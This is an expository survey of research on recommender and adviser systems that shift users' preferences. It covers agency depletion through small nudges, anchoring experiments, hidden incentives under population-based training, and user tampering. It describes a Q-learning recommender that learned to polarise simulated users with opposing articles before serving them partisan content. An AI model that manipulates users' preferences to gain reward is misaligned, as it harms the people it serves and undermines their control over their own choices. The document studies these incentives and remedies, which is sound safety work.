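The result depends entirely on an invented rule for how trust grows, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet warn against building such rules into a model. They argue that people refuse advice for many reasons, so a model that assumes one of them may be wrong. They also conjecture that realistic problems would become intractable if adherence depended on the adviser's policy. They prefer to track adherence from data, assuming that it changes slowly or in occasional jumps. This is safer, but it leaves out the adviser's own effect on trust. Once trust is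 part of the state, the adviser can plan to raise it, and it benefits from a more trusting runner even if its advice has not improved.

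## How small nudges can narrow a user's choices

The models of adherence describe how advice changes what a user does, and they mostly treat each option's value to the user as fixed. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, let those values change. They simulate an adviser that learns which of four options is best and slightly raises an option's value each time it recommends that option. Each increase is far smaller than the random changes that happen anyway, yet after 10,000 steps the user effectively has one option left.

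Many definitions of a safe AI system are based on the idea that it should be *intent-aligned*, meaning that it does what people would judge to fit their intentions. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that this standard is too weak if the system can influence those intentions, and the simulations support this broader claim.

### Serving intentions that advice can change

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that people form goals under biological and social pressure, and that an adviser adds to this pressure. People may not notice, because they can feel in control without being in control. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that evolution gave humans this feeling as a stand-in for real control, which worked while people who felt in control usually were. They also find no biological limit on how far a person's values can shift.

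A commenter on the paper's online summary objected that people typically value agency, or control over their own lives, so a system that learned human values well would protect it. The author who replied broadly agreed, but argued that agency needs priority over other values because values are so flexible. Learning a value accurately does not protect it if the system is also weakening it. If the runner's wish for variety fades as the app narrows her training, and the app tracks her wishes accurately, it will give variety less and less weight.

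Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew illustrate the problem with two causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The first represents current approaches to safety and has no cycles and no arrow leading into human evaluation. The second has a cycle, because the system influences the people who evaluate it. They are right that the first diagram leaves out this influence, but adding the missing arrow does not require a cycle. The runner's taste on Monday affects her rating, the rating affects Tuesday's recommendation, and the recommendation affects her taste on Wednesday. A diagram with a separate node for each day contains all of this feedback, and no arrow points back in time. An MDP already has this form, so the standard tools of causal analysis still apply.

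### Four options of equal value

In the first simulation, four options pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 units, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. Each pays 1 unit on average, so an adviser with perfect knowledge would have no reason to prefer any of them. The simulated adviser estimates their values by temporal-difference learning with a step size of 0.1, so each result moves an option's estimate a tenth of the way towards what the option just paid. Over 10,000 steps, this adviser ranked the four options first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time.

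The differences come from how the estimates change over time. The estimate for the safe option settles at 1. The estimate for the option that pays 100 is usually close to zero, but a win raises it by about 10, and it then shrinks by a tenth at every step without a win. If the adviser updates every estimate at every step, this one stays above 1 for about 22 steps after each win. Wins come once in 100 steps on average, so it should be above 1 about 20% of the time. The figure in the simulation is slightly lower, at 18%, because another option sometimes has an even higher estimate. The adviser's rankings depend on how often each option pays as well as on how much it pays on average.

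This bias is mild and does not harm the user, but it shows that an adviser can have leanings that come only from its learning rule rather than from anything the user wants.

### A nudge 1/200 the size of the noise

In the second simulation, the values of the options drift at random to represent gradual changes in the world or in the person. The best option changes from time to time, and the user's choices stay varied.

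The third simulation adds the adviser's influence. At each step the adviser works out which option is best and suggests it, which raises that option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. Within a single run of 10,000 steps, one option's value climbs, the user becomes more and more likely to choose it, and eventually all of her reward comes from it. Over 100 runs, the average total reward is much larger than without the adviser.

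The reward rose because the nudges increased the value of one of four equally good options, not because the adviser found a better one. An evaluation that looked only at reward would still count the adviser as a success. The simulation does not distinguish between an option that really improves, as when a restaurant gets better because an app keeps sending it customers, and one that the user simply comes to like more. A real improvement benefits her by any standard, but if only her taste has changed, whether she has gained depends on whether the new taste is the right one to measure by.

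### Why the small push adds up

A steady nudge of size $d$ moves a value by $nd$ after $n$ steps. Independent random steps with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ partly cancel, so they typically move it by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The nudge's effect therefore grows faster over time than the random drift.

A rough check, not from the paper, illustrates the 1/200 case. Suppose each random step is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.58, and each nudge is 0.005.

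| Steps | Total nudge | Typical random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 58 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 183 |

The two are equal after about 13,300 steps. How long that takes depends on how often the adviser acts. An app that recommends three training sessions a week would take 64 years to make 10,000 recommendations, while a video feed that shows a hundred clips a day would take just over three months.

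Even after 10,000 steps, the user could not detect the nudge from her own experience, because chance alone often produces a shift as large as 50. A company could detect it easily by comparing a hundred people who used the adviser with a hundred who did not, provided that the nudges favoured the same option for everyone. Each group's average would drift by only about 6 through chance.

The check also shows that the mild bias in the first simulation is too small to explain the result. If the adviser kept dividing its suggestions in the proportions 23, 28, 31 and 18, the four options would each receive between 9 and 15.5 units of nudge. The largest gap between them would be only 6.5 units, compared with random drift of 58. For one option to gain a large lead, the suggestions have to concentrate on it. Feedback concentrates them because each suggestion raises an option's value, and a higher value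 makes the adviser more likely to suggest that option again.

The check can't explain why choices stayed varied without a nudge. Four values drifting randomly without limits would also move tens of units apart, and one could lead for a long time by luck. The variety must therefore depend on how the simulation limits the values or turns them into choices.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew also tried a static adviser, which knows the user's original values and never updates them. Other researchers had proposed this as a remedy for recommenders that polarise their users, since an adviser that judges everything by the original values has no incentive to change them. The results were similar to those with the learning adviser, so removing this incentive did not stop the adviser from influencing the user. Even without a feedback loop, a static adviser whose fixed estimates rank one option first gives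 all its nudges to that option, and the whole 50 units accumulate there.

### A separate term for agency

As a remedy, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew propose that an adviser should evaluate agency separately from everything else it pursues. They define agency as a forward-looking ability to select goals that serve one's well-being, free from domination by others and with the means to reach them. Let $g_{i,t}$ be the person's goal $i$ at time $t$, and let $f(g_{i,t})$ be what that goal contributes to her agency. Her total agency is the sum

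$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

The term that the adviser adds to its objective scores an action $a$ by the contributions after the action, with a different weight on any that have fallen:

$$K(F_t, a) = \sum_i U_i(a)\, f(g_{i,t+1}), \qquad U_i(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(g_{i,t+1}) \ge f(g_{i,t}) \\ \zeta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The adviser then chooses the action with the highest sum of $K$ and the ordinary score for serving the person's intentions. (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew write this as a minimisation, but a penalty on lost goals works only if the adviser maximises the sum.) If an action affects several people, $K$ sums over all their goals.

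Suppose the runner has two goals, racing well and running with friends for pleasure, each of which contributes 3. Easy runs leave both unchanged, for a total of 6. A programme of intervals raises racing to 5 and lowers running for pleasure to 2. Without a penalty, the intervals score higher, at 7. With $\zeta = -1$, they score $5 - 2 = 3$, and the app recommends them only if they score at least 3 more than easy runs on her stated intentions.

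The formula has a defect when $\zeta$ is negative and finite. A harsher programme that destroyed her pleasure in running, leaving that goal at 0, would score $5 - 0 = 5$, higher than the programme that only reduced it, because $\zeta$ multiplies what remains of the goal. A penalty on the amount lost would rank the two programmes correctly.

Calculating agency separately also gives limited protection if the adviser then adds it to the rest, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew allow for a hard limit, which sets $\zeta$ to minus infinity so that the adviser may not reduce any goal at all. The effect depends on $f$, which they leave open. If $f$ is the value of each option in the simulations, random drift lowers at least one of the four values at almost every step, whatever the adviser does, so the limit would rule out every action.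 If the adviser instead compared the result with what would have happened had it said nothing, the limit would allow the process that narrowed the user's choices, because the nudge as they describe it raises one value and need not lower the others.

If $f$ is instead the probability that the user chooses each option, the limit does prevent narrowing, but it also prevents advice from having any effect, because the probabilities sum to 1, so making one option more likely makes another less likely. A workable limit would have to allow some change and distinguish harmful losses from harmless ones, which is the hard part.

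*Position* (2024), a later conference paper on the same proposal, makes more cautious claims. The 2023 summary says that AI systems must compute agency separately to be safe, and that human agency will eventually vanish if they don't. The 2024 abstract says that preserving agency "may be a more robust standard" and "may need to be separated". The simulations are easier to reconcile with the 2024 claims.

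### What the simulations take for granted

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew built the nudge into the simulation. The adviser doesn't learn to influence the user or choose how strongly to do so, so the simulation doesn't test whether advisers learn to influence people because they are rewarded for it. It shows only that choices can narrow without anyone intending it if each recommendation makes an option slightly more valuable and these increases last.

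The result depends mostly on the second condition, that the simulated user never gets bored and never returns to old habits. Suppose instead that 1% of any departure from her original values disappears at each step. Under the assumptions of the earlier check, the nudges then stop accumulating at 0.5 units, where each step's loss equals its gain. Random drift levels off at around 4 units, so however long the simulation runs, the nudges' total effect stays at about an eighth of the noise and has little influence on what the user chooses. The accumulated shift is the size of one nudge divided by the fraction lost per step, so a user whose values returned a hundred times more slowly could eventually shift by 50 units. Whether small nudges matter in practice therefore depends on how quickly people recover from them, which can be measured.

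If a recommendation changed an option's value only when the user followed it, an adherence of 0.4 would reduce the 50 units to 20.

The equal average rewards may make narrowing look easier than it is. Every option yields 1 unit on average, so an adviser that favours one sees no drop in reward to correct it. If one option were clearly better for the user, an adviser that favoured another would at first get less reward, which would push it back towards the better option unless the nudges had already made the two equally rewarding.

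The number of options a person still uses is also a crude measure of agency. In the simulation, the other three options remain available after the user stops choosing them. Her narrower choice could be a loss, or she could have found what suits her. A runner who tries everything and settles on trail running has fewer habits but no less control over her life. An app could raise the count without helping her by offering ten interval sessions that barely differ. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew define agency as an ability to select goals, but the simulations record only which options the user selects.

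### Do recommendations change what people like?

Experiments can test whether advice changes what people value. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory studies of whether a predicted rating influences the rating a person then gives. They expected *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. An earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives the designs and results in detail.

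In the first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. Some saw a "prediction" of their own rating, which the researchers had set at either 1.5 or 4.5. When the prediction appeared before the episode, people who saw the high number gave an average of 3.48 stars and people who saw the low number gave 2.78. People who saw no prediction gave 3.22.

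The gap was about as large when the number appeared only after the episode, too late to affect how much people enjoyed watching, with averages of 3.43 and 2.88. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring probably occurs when a person forms her answer. If an adviser learns from ratings, its own predictions therefore contaminate its data. This result does not show that the predictions changed anybody's taste in comedy.

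The wording also mattered. Among participants who were told that the system was at an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative, the gap between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25 stars, too little to distinguish from chance in groups of about 30. An adviser that states its uncertainty may therefore get less distorted ratings.

The second study used a real recommendation algorithm and 197 new participants. For each participant, the algorithm picked a programme they had not seen and predicted their rating. The researchers showed some participants the prediction unchanged, showed others the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and showed the rest no prediction. On average, ratings were 0.40 stars above the original prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. Relative to the original prediction, people who saw it unaltered gave almost exactly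 the same ratings as people who saw none, so the distortion came from the false numbers rather than from seeing a prediction at all.

In the third study, 61 people rated jokes, with predictions altered by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for every star of alteration, and the relationship was roughly linear. The effect varied widely between people. Most people's ratings rose and fell with the altered predictions, but for some the correlation was slightly negative.

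These results support one part of the nudge assumption, since small influences had proportionately small effects and there was no threshold below which people ignored them. They say little about accumulation, because the researchers measured ratings immediately and did not test whether the effect lasted. It is possible to work out what pure anchoring would imply. Take 0.35 as the strength of the effect, and suppose that a person's underlying opinion $r$ stays the same. If she sees a prediction $p$, she reports

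$$r + 0.35\,(p - r)$$

An adviser whose prediction is 1 star too high will measure an error of only 0.65 stars, so it will look more accurate than it is. If it adopts the user's reported rating as its next prediction, that prediction will be 0.35 stars too high, the one after it about 0.12, and the error will soon disappear. If the adviser instead always displays 1 star more than it believes, the reported rating will rise towards a level about 0.54 stars above the user's real opinion and stop there. This persistent push produces a limited distortion, whereas in the simulations of Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew the distortion keeps growing. To reproduce that growth, each rating would have to change the user's underlying opinion and not just the report of it.

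In later work on ratings, *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compare personalised predictions with the average ratings that online shops display, which may also act as anchors. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), they examine how the design of rating displays could reduce the bias, and note that recommendations affect people's economic behaviour as well as the ratings they give.

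The slot-machine study by Pandya and colleagues found that suggestions affected later choices, as players came to name the suggested machines first. But the players wanted to win throughout, and the suggestions changed their beliefs about which machines paid. A test of the nudge assumption would need to follow people for months, give some of them no recommendations, and then measure what they all choose when the adviser is absent.

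### Tastes that follow past choices

A recommender can also change preferences through what the user consumes. Agarwal and Brown, in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a user whose tastes depend on her history. In each round the recommender shows a menu of $k$ items out of $n$, and the user picks one. Her memory is a vector $v$ that records the share of her past choices that went to each item. A *preference model* turns the memory into a score $s_{v,i}$ between 0 and 1 for every item, and she picks item $i$ from the menu $K$ with probability

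$$\frac{s_{v,i}}{\sum_{j \in K} s_{v,j}}$$

If choosing an item raises its later score, the user can go down what Agarwal and Brown call a "rabbit hole".

Each choice in this model matters less than the one before because it makes up a smaller part of a longer history. This slows change in both directions. If a quarter of a viewer's first 1,000 videos were about cooking and the next 500 all are, the share rises to a half. Nothing in the model prevents the share from returning to a quarter, but she would have to watch 1,500 videos on other subjects, three times as many as it took to reach a half.

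Agarwal and Brown also assume that every item's score stays above some minimum $\lambda$, so no item loses all its appeal. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a menu of four, the user picks any item she sees at least 3% of the time. In the simulations of Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, by contrast, three of the four options all but disappear. But the minimum $\lambda$ does not protect items left off the menu, so a user can still lose an option she would enjoy because she never sees it. The recommender also cannot produce some patterns of preference, whatever sequence of menus it shows, because the preference model determines how the user responds to her own history.

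To keep consumption varied, Agarwal and Brown require the shares of the items chosen to have a minimum *entropy*,

$$H(v) = -\sum_i v_i \log v_i$$

which is highest when the shares are equal and zero when one item has everything. Taking $e^{H}$ converts this into an effective number of options. The shares of 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% in the first simulation come to 3.9 options, and a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% comes to 1.2. This is more informative than counting, which gives 4 in both cases, but it still measures what the user consumes and not what she is free to choose.

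The entropy requirement also helps the recommender. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee to approach the performance of the best fixed way of choosing menus, even with full knowledge of the preference model. In one of their examples, good results late on require an irreversible early commitment, and the recommender has no advance information about which commitment will succeed. If the comparison includes only sufficiently varied patterns of consumption, and the user's preference model is simple enough to learn from a narrow range of histories, their algorithm's total regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The algorithm first keeps the user's history close to evenly balanced while it learns how her tastes respond, and only then starts to pursue reward.

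Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew expect optimisation to narrow people's options unless designers add a separate safeguard. Agarwal and Brown's result implies that avoiding this narrowing can serve a recommender's own objective, at least when the rewards from different items may change and narrowed tastes are slow to reverse. The incentive is weaker for a company that is confident about which items will bring high rewards.

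Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether an adviser should try to leave preferences alone. They hold that people construct their preferences partly through interaction with technology, and they treat alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences develop over time. On this view, an app that keeps the runner's training varied also shapes her taste, because she can come to like variety by using it.

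## When the adviser gains by changing the user

In the simulations of Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, the adviser influenced the user as a side effect of its recommendations. An adviser that learns from ratings or clicks can also gain by influencing the user, because she may give it more of them once her tastes have changed.

### Four claims about influence

Someone who says that a recommender manipulates people may be making any of four claims:

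- The adviser affects the user.
- It would gain by affecting her.
- Its learning algorithm can discover this.
- It has learned to do it.

Each claim presupposes the ones above it but doesn't imply the next. The runner's app affects her if interval sessions have any chance of converting her to fast running. An app that maximises discounted stars gains by converting her if that chance is one in four per session, because doing so is worth 40.8 discounted stars against 40 for easy runs, but not if the chance is one in five. An app with a discount rate of 0 compares only today's stars, two for an interval session and four for an easy run, so it would ordinarily never discover the gain even if there is one. An app that could discover the gain may not have done so yet.

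*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for the last three claims. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. An *influence incentive* only has to be present, meaning that changing the user would raise the adviser's objective, whether or not the adviser ever learns to do it.

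### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to look for such incentives before training the adviser. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, a causal diagram without loops whose nodes are decisions, utilities (the quantities the agent maximises) or ordinary features of the world. An arrow into a decision marks what the agent can observe when it decides.

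For the runner, the decision is today's recommendation and the utility is her ratings. One route between them is direct, because she rates today's session. Another goes through her taste:

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{preference state} \to \text{later rating}$$

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* to capture the value of that second route by itself. Let $\mathcal U$ be the total utility, $\mathbf{pa}^D$ what the agent observes when it decides, and $X$ the variable in question. Write $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ for the total utility if $X$ turned out as it would have done under decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision the agent really took. There is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

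$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big]$$

The definition covers one decision at a time, so we must first choose a policy for later decisions. With a one-in-four chance of conversion, the best policy is to recommend intervals until she converts, which is worth 40.8 stars. Suppose she does today's intervals but her taste stays as an easy run would have left it. The total drops to $2 + 0.9 \times 40.8$, or 38.7. The effect on her taste is therefore worth about 2.1 stars, slightly more than the 2 stars the app gives up by not recommending an easy run.

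Often the numbers are unknown, but the diagram can still show whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, some choice of numbers creates an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility.

In their own example, a system chooses posts to maximise clicks. The user's opinions *before* she sees the posts affect her clicks, but the system can't change them, so it has no incentive of this kind to do so. Her opinions *afterwards* lie on a path from posts to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to influence them. For instance, if emotional users are easier to predict, the system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. If her opinions changed without affecting any utility, the change would be a side effect, and the diagram would show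 no incentive to cause it.

The method's inventors acknowledge its limits. It requires knowing which variables affect which, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is compared with others.

An instrumental control incentive also doesn't mean that the best policy changes the user. With a one in five chance of conversion, the app does best to recommend easy runs for ever, which is worth 40. If it could combine today's easy run with the effect that intervals have on her taste, it would expect $4 + 0.9\,(0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 40) = 41.8$. The incentive therefore exists by the definition, but recommending intervals to change her taste would lose more reward than it gained. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly separates incentives from intentions. Intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether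 optimal policies would benefit or suffer if the agent gained control over the variable. Auditors who found only the path in the diagram would have no grounds for saying that the app was trying to change her.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies these diagrams to recommenders of news and social media. Such a system usually represents a user by her recent clicks, without the reasons for them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have opened the same three articles on student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's interests, which recommendations can change and which affects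 later clicks. The resulting path from recommendations through interests to clicks is of the kind that allows an incentive to change those interests.

They define *user tampering* at two levels. It is "learnable" if the recommender can affect the user's interests and would get more reward by doing so. Despite the name, this does not depend on the learning algorithm, so it corresponds to what Krueger and colleagues call an incentive that is present, rather than one that is revealed. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy differs from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

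The comparison with another world makes the definition precise but also broad. Suppose users tire of a topic when they see too much of it, and a recommender learns to vary what it shows. If recommendations did not affect users' interests, it would have no incentive to do this, so the definition counts it as exploiting user tampering, even though most people would call the behaviour considerate. The definition identifies policies that take their own influence into account, but someone still has to decide which of those are objectionable.

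#### The Q-learning experiment

To find out whether an ordinary algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. A recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for every click. It can see how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked, but not her probabilities of clicking, which start as follows:

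| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Left-wing and right-wing users become more partisan when they see articles from the other side. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplies her probability of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor with an average above 1, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on a heavily simplified version of field research, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The main text caps the probabilities at 0.75, while an appendix gives a cap of 1.

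Thirty left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks on average from the strong-left user if her tastes didn't change. Suppose the factor is always 1.1, a figure chosen here for illustration. Showing her seven right-wing articles first would then raise her probability of clicking left-wing ones to the cap of 0.75. Those seven would earn only 0.7 clicks on average, but 23 left-wing articles after them would earn 17.25, for a total of about 18. With a factor of 1.02, the recommender could still polarise her, but it would gain no clicks by doing so, however many right-wing articles it showed.

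Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a tabular Q-learner with a discount rate of 0.999. Industrial systems mostly use neural networks, but tabular Q-learning provably converges to the best policy, so if the system had not tampered with users, poor learning could not have been the reason. They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what type of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they did click on. With right-wing users it followed the same pattern, with left and right swapped. The centrist user, who cannot be polarised in the simulation, mostly got centrist articles throughout. Kasirzadeh and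 Evans found the same pattern when they retrained the recommender, and also with four users who were not in its training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the Q-learner's rewards with those of a cruder recommender, which picks sources at random for the first third of the episode and then shows whichever source has had the highest click rate. The cruder recommender earned about as much, and it polarises some users only by accident, during its random phase. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the Q-learner reliably learned the manipulative policy even though a policy not aimed at polarising users did nearly as well. The result is also mildly encouraging for designers, who could have ruled out the manipulative policy in this environment without losing many clicks.

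The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can learn to tamper when the opportunity exists, the effect is strong enough and the algorithm plans far enough ahead, but it doesn't show that deployed recommenders do so. The researchers wrote the polarising rule into the environment, and they describe the whole set-up as highly abstracted. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis prompted by an earlier version of their paper, instead considers the danger of an operator who deliberately rewards the agent for moving people's political beliefs. Removing accidental incentives would not protect against this, because the influence is the goal the designers set.

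### How short-sighted training can still reward influence

A simple precaution would be to reward the adviser only for the user's immediate response. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works in a study of *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in the data an algorithm receives caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For a recommender, the shift can be in who uses the service or in what its users like. The shift need not be harmful, since an effective collision alarm also changes its own data, as intended, by making collisions rarer.

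In two very simple tests, a learner can do better later by doing worse now. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so zero is the best guess for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next.

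In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot see:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by half a point now and lowers it by a whole point at the next step. An agent with a discount rate of 0 should therefore defect every time. Cooperation stands for giving up reward now to change the environment, so a short-sighted agent passes the test by *not* cooperating.

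Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests, but many failed once Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, a common technique that trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly adjusts their settings. Each learner still optimises only its immediate reward. But a learner that happens to have cooperated for a while is receiving the benefits when selection occurs, so it scores well and the procedure copies it. The outer loop therefore has a longer horizon than the individual learners, which exposes the system as a whole to an incentive that was hidden from them. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures.

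Agents failed even when selection took place after every step, so the longer horizon is not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and is now receiving the reward for it. They found the same effect in a plain Q-learner with a discount rate of 0 and no outer loop. In three runs out of five, it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the learner rarely changed its behaviour, it was mostly cooperating when the rewards of earlier cooperation arrived, and its value estimates attributed those rewards to the current move.

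A person can also act as the outer loop. Suppose a company runs several versions of the training app, each built to maximise today's stars, and by chance some recommend intervals more often than others. If each interval session converts one runner in four, a version that recommends only intervals averages two stars at first. By the fifth session it averages 4.05, more than the four stars for easy runs. A manager who compares the versions after a month and keeps the best-rated one selects for changing people's taste, even though no version planned to change it.

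#### Swapping contexts

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its environment, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the sacrifice no longer helps the first learner survive selection. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without an outer loop, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection at every step.

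It did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which a small neural network recommends articles to several types of user. A user's interest in a topic grows whenever the network puts an article on that topic at the top of the page. Users also become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the user base typically shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Users' interests drift in this simulation by design, so the finding is that population-based training increased the drift.

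In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran this simulation and learned more about why swapping fails. Moving between environments slowed learning at first, and users' interests drifted less. But the variety of users eventually made the recommender more accurate, and because accurate recommendations show people more of what they already like, their interests then drifted *more*. Farquhar and colleagues add that swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because a learner keeps returning to the same environments. Kasirzadeh and Evans had another reservation about the simulation, which used small networks under population-based training, because modern recommenders don't learn that way. Their own experiment partly addresses this concern by reaching a similar conclusion with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and no outer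 loop, though with a long horizon.

### Removing the incentive with a short horizon

A discount rate of 0 removes the adviser's direct incentive to plan changes in its user. In the polarisation experiment, a recommender that optimised only for the next click would have no incentive to show right-wing articles to someone it had already identified as left-wing.

An app that looks only one session ahead gives up every benefit that takes longer to appear. If intervals are only worth doing because of the rest that follows, the app can't account for their value. It also can't plan to earn the runner's trust, or take into account that today's session will leave her exhausted. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard the ability to look ahead as the main attraction of reinforcement learning for recommenders. They suggest a compromise in which several models share the decision, and only the models that represent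 other parties, such as the creators of the content, plan ahead. This may just move the incentive to change users into the creators' models, since a creator also gains when users come to prefer her work.

Even a completely short-sighted adviser influences people. Suppose the runner had initially rated intervals 4.1 stars and easy runs 4. The app would recommend intervals every time because she already liked them slightly better, and she would lose her taste for easy running exactly as fast as she would with an app that planned to bring about that loss. The app would also be unable to detect this change.

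### Rewarding the adviser from a fixed model of the user

Everitt and colleagues propose to keep the long horizon and change the source of the reward. The designers first train a separate model of the user's preferences. The recommender is then rewarded for the clicks this model *predicts*, whatever the user actually does. Her opinions may still change, but no arrow leads from her changed opinions to the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and therefore to offer things she would like.

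If the app always rates runs using a model of the runner's preferences made in March, easy runs get four stars and intervals get two. The app gains nothing by changing her preferences, so it recommends easy runs. But if she joins a running club in May and comes to love speed through her new friends, the app will keep recommending easy runs, which she would now give three stars, even though she would give intervals five. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same difficulty with a user who becomes interested in politics on her own. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to build a detailed enough model of a person's preferences, or how to update it for natural changes without also including changes the recommender caused.

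On their analysis, several related remedies cannot be used for recommenders. Researchers devised them for agents that interfere with their own reward function, and the remedies rely on the assumption that the hidden quantity defining the reward has no effect on what happens next. In a recommender, that quantity is the user's interests, which do have an effect because they determine her clicks, and the recommender has to learn from clicks.

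Updating the model every month would keep it current, but an adviser that plans beyond the next update would again gain by changing the user to influence that update. To remove this incentive, the adviser would have to plan as if the current model were permanent.

A fixed model still affects the user, as did the static adviser that Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew tested. If the runner slightly prefers intervals, the fixed model recommends only intervals.

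### Ignoring reward gained through preferences

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the fixed model by dividing the state into an ordinary part $S$ and a *delicate* part $Z$. Delicate features are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political views might be an example, since it may be wrong for a designer to rank them. The adviser should have no incentive to control $Z$ but should remain free to plan for everything else.

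They achieve this with a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the reward that an action brings about by routes that avoid $Z$. To score a possible action $a$, the designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out how the delicate state would develop after it. They then calculate

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\;\mathbf Z_{\bar a},\;a}$$

which is the return from taking $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ later, *if the delicate state developed as it would have done under* $\bar a$. In the diagram, this deletes the arrows into future values of $Z$ from the present and later actions and from the ordinary state. The adviser cannot earn anything by changing $Z$, because the calculation fills in the same values of $Z$ whatever it does.

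Designers can fill them in three ways. The best is to simulate what would happen under a trustworthy reference policy. If they can't do that, they can assume a rule for how $Z$ changes by itself or hold $Z$ at its current value.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets it there too late, for a reward of 1. A short path is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. An agent whose path-specific objective treats the person's position as the delicate state calculates as if he will stay where he is. Pushing him therefore adds no value in its calculation, and it takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

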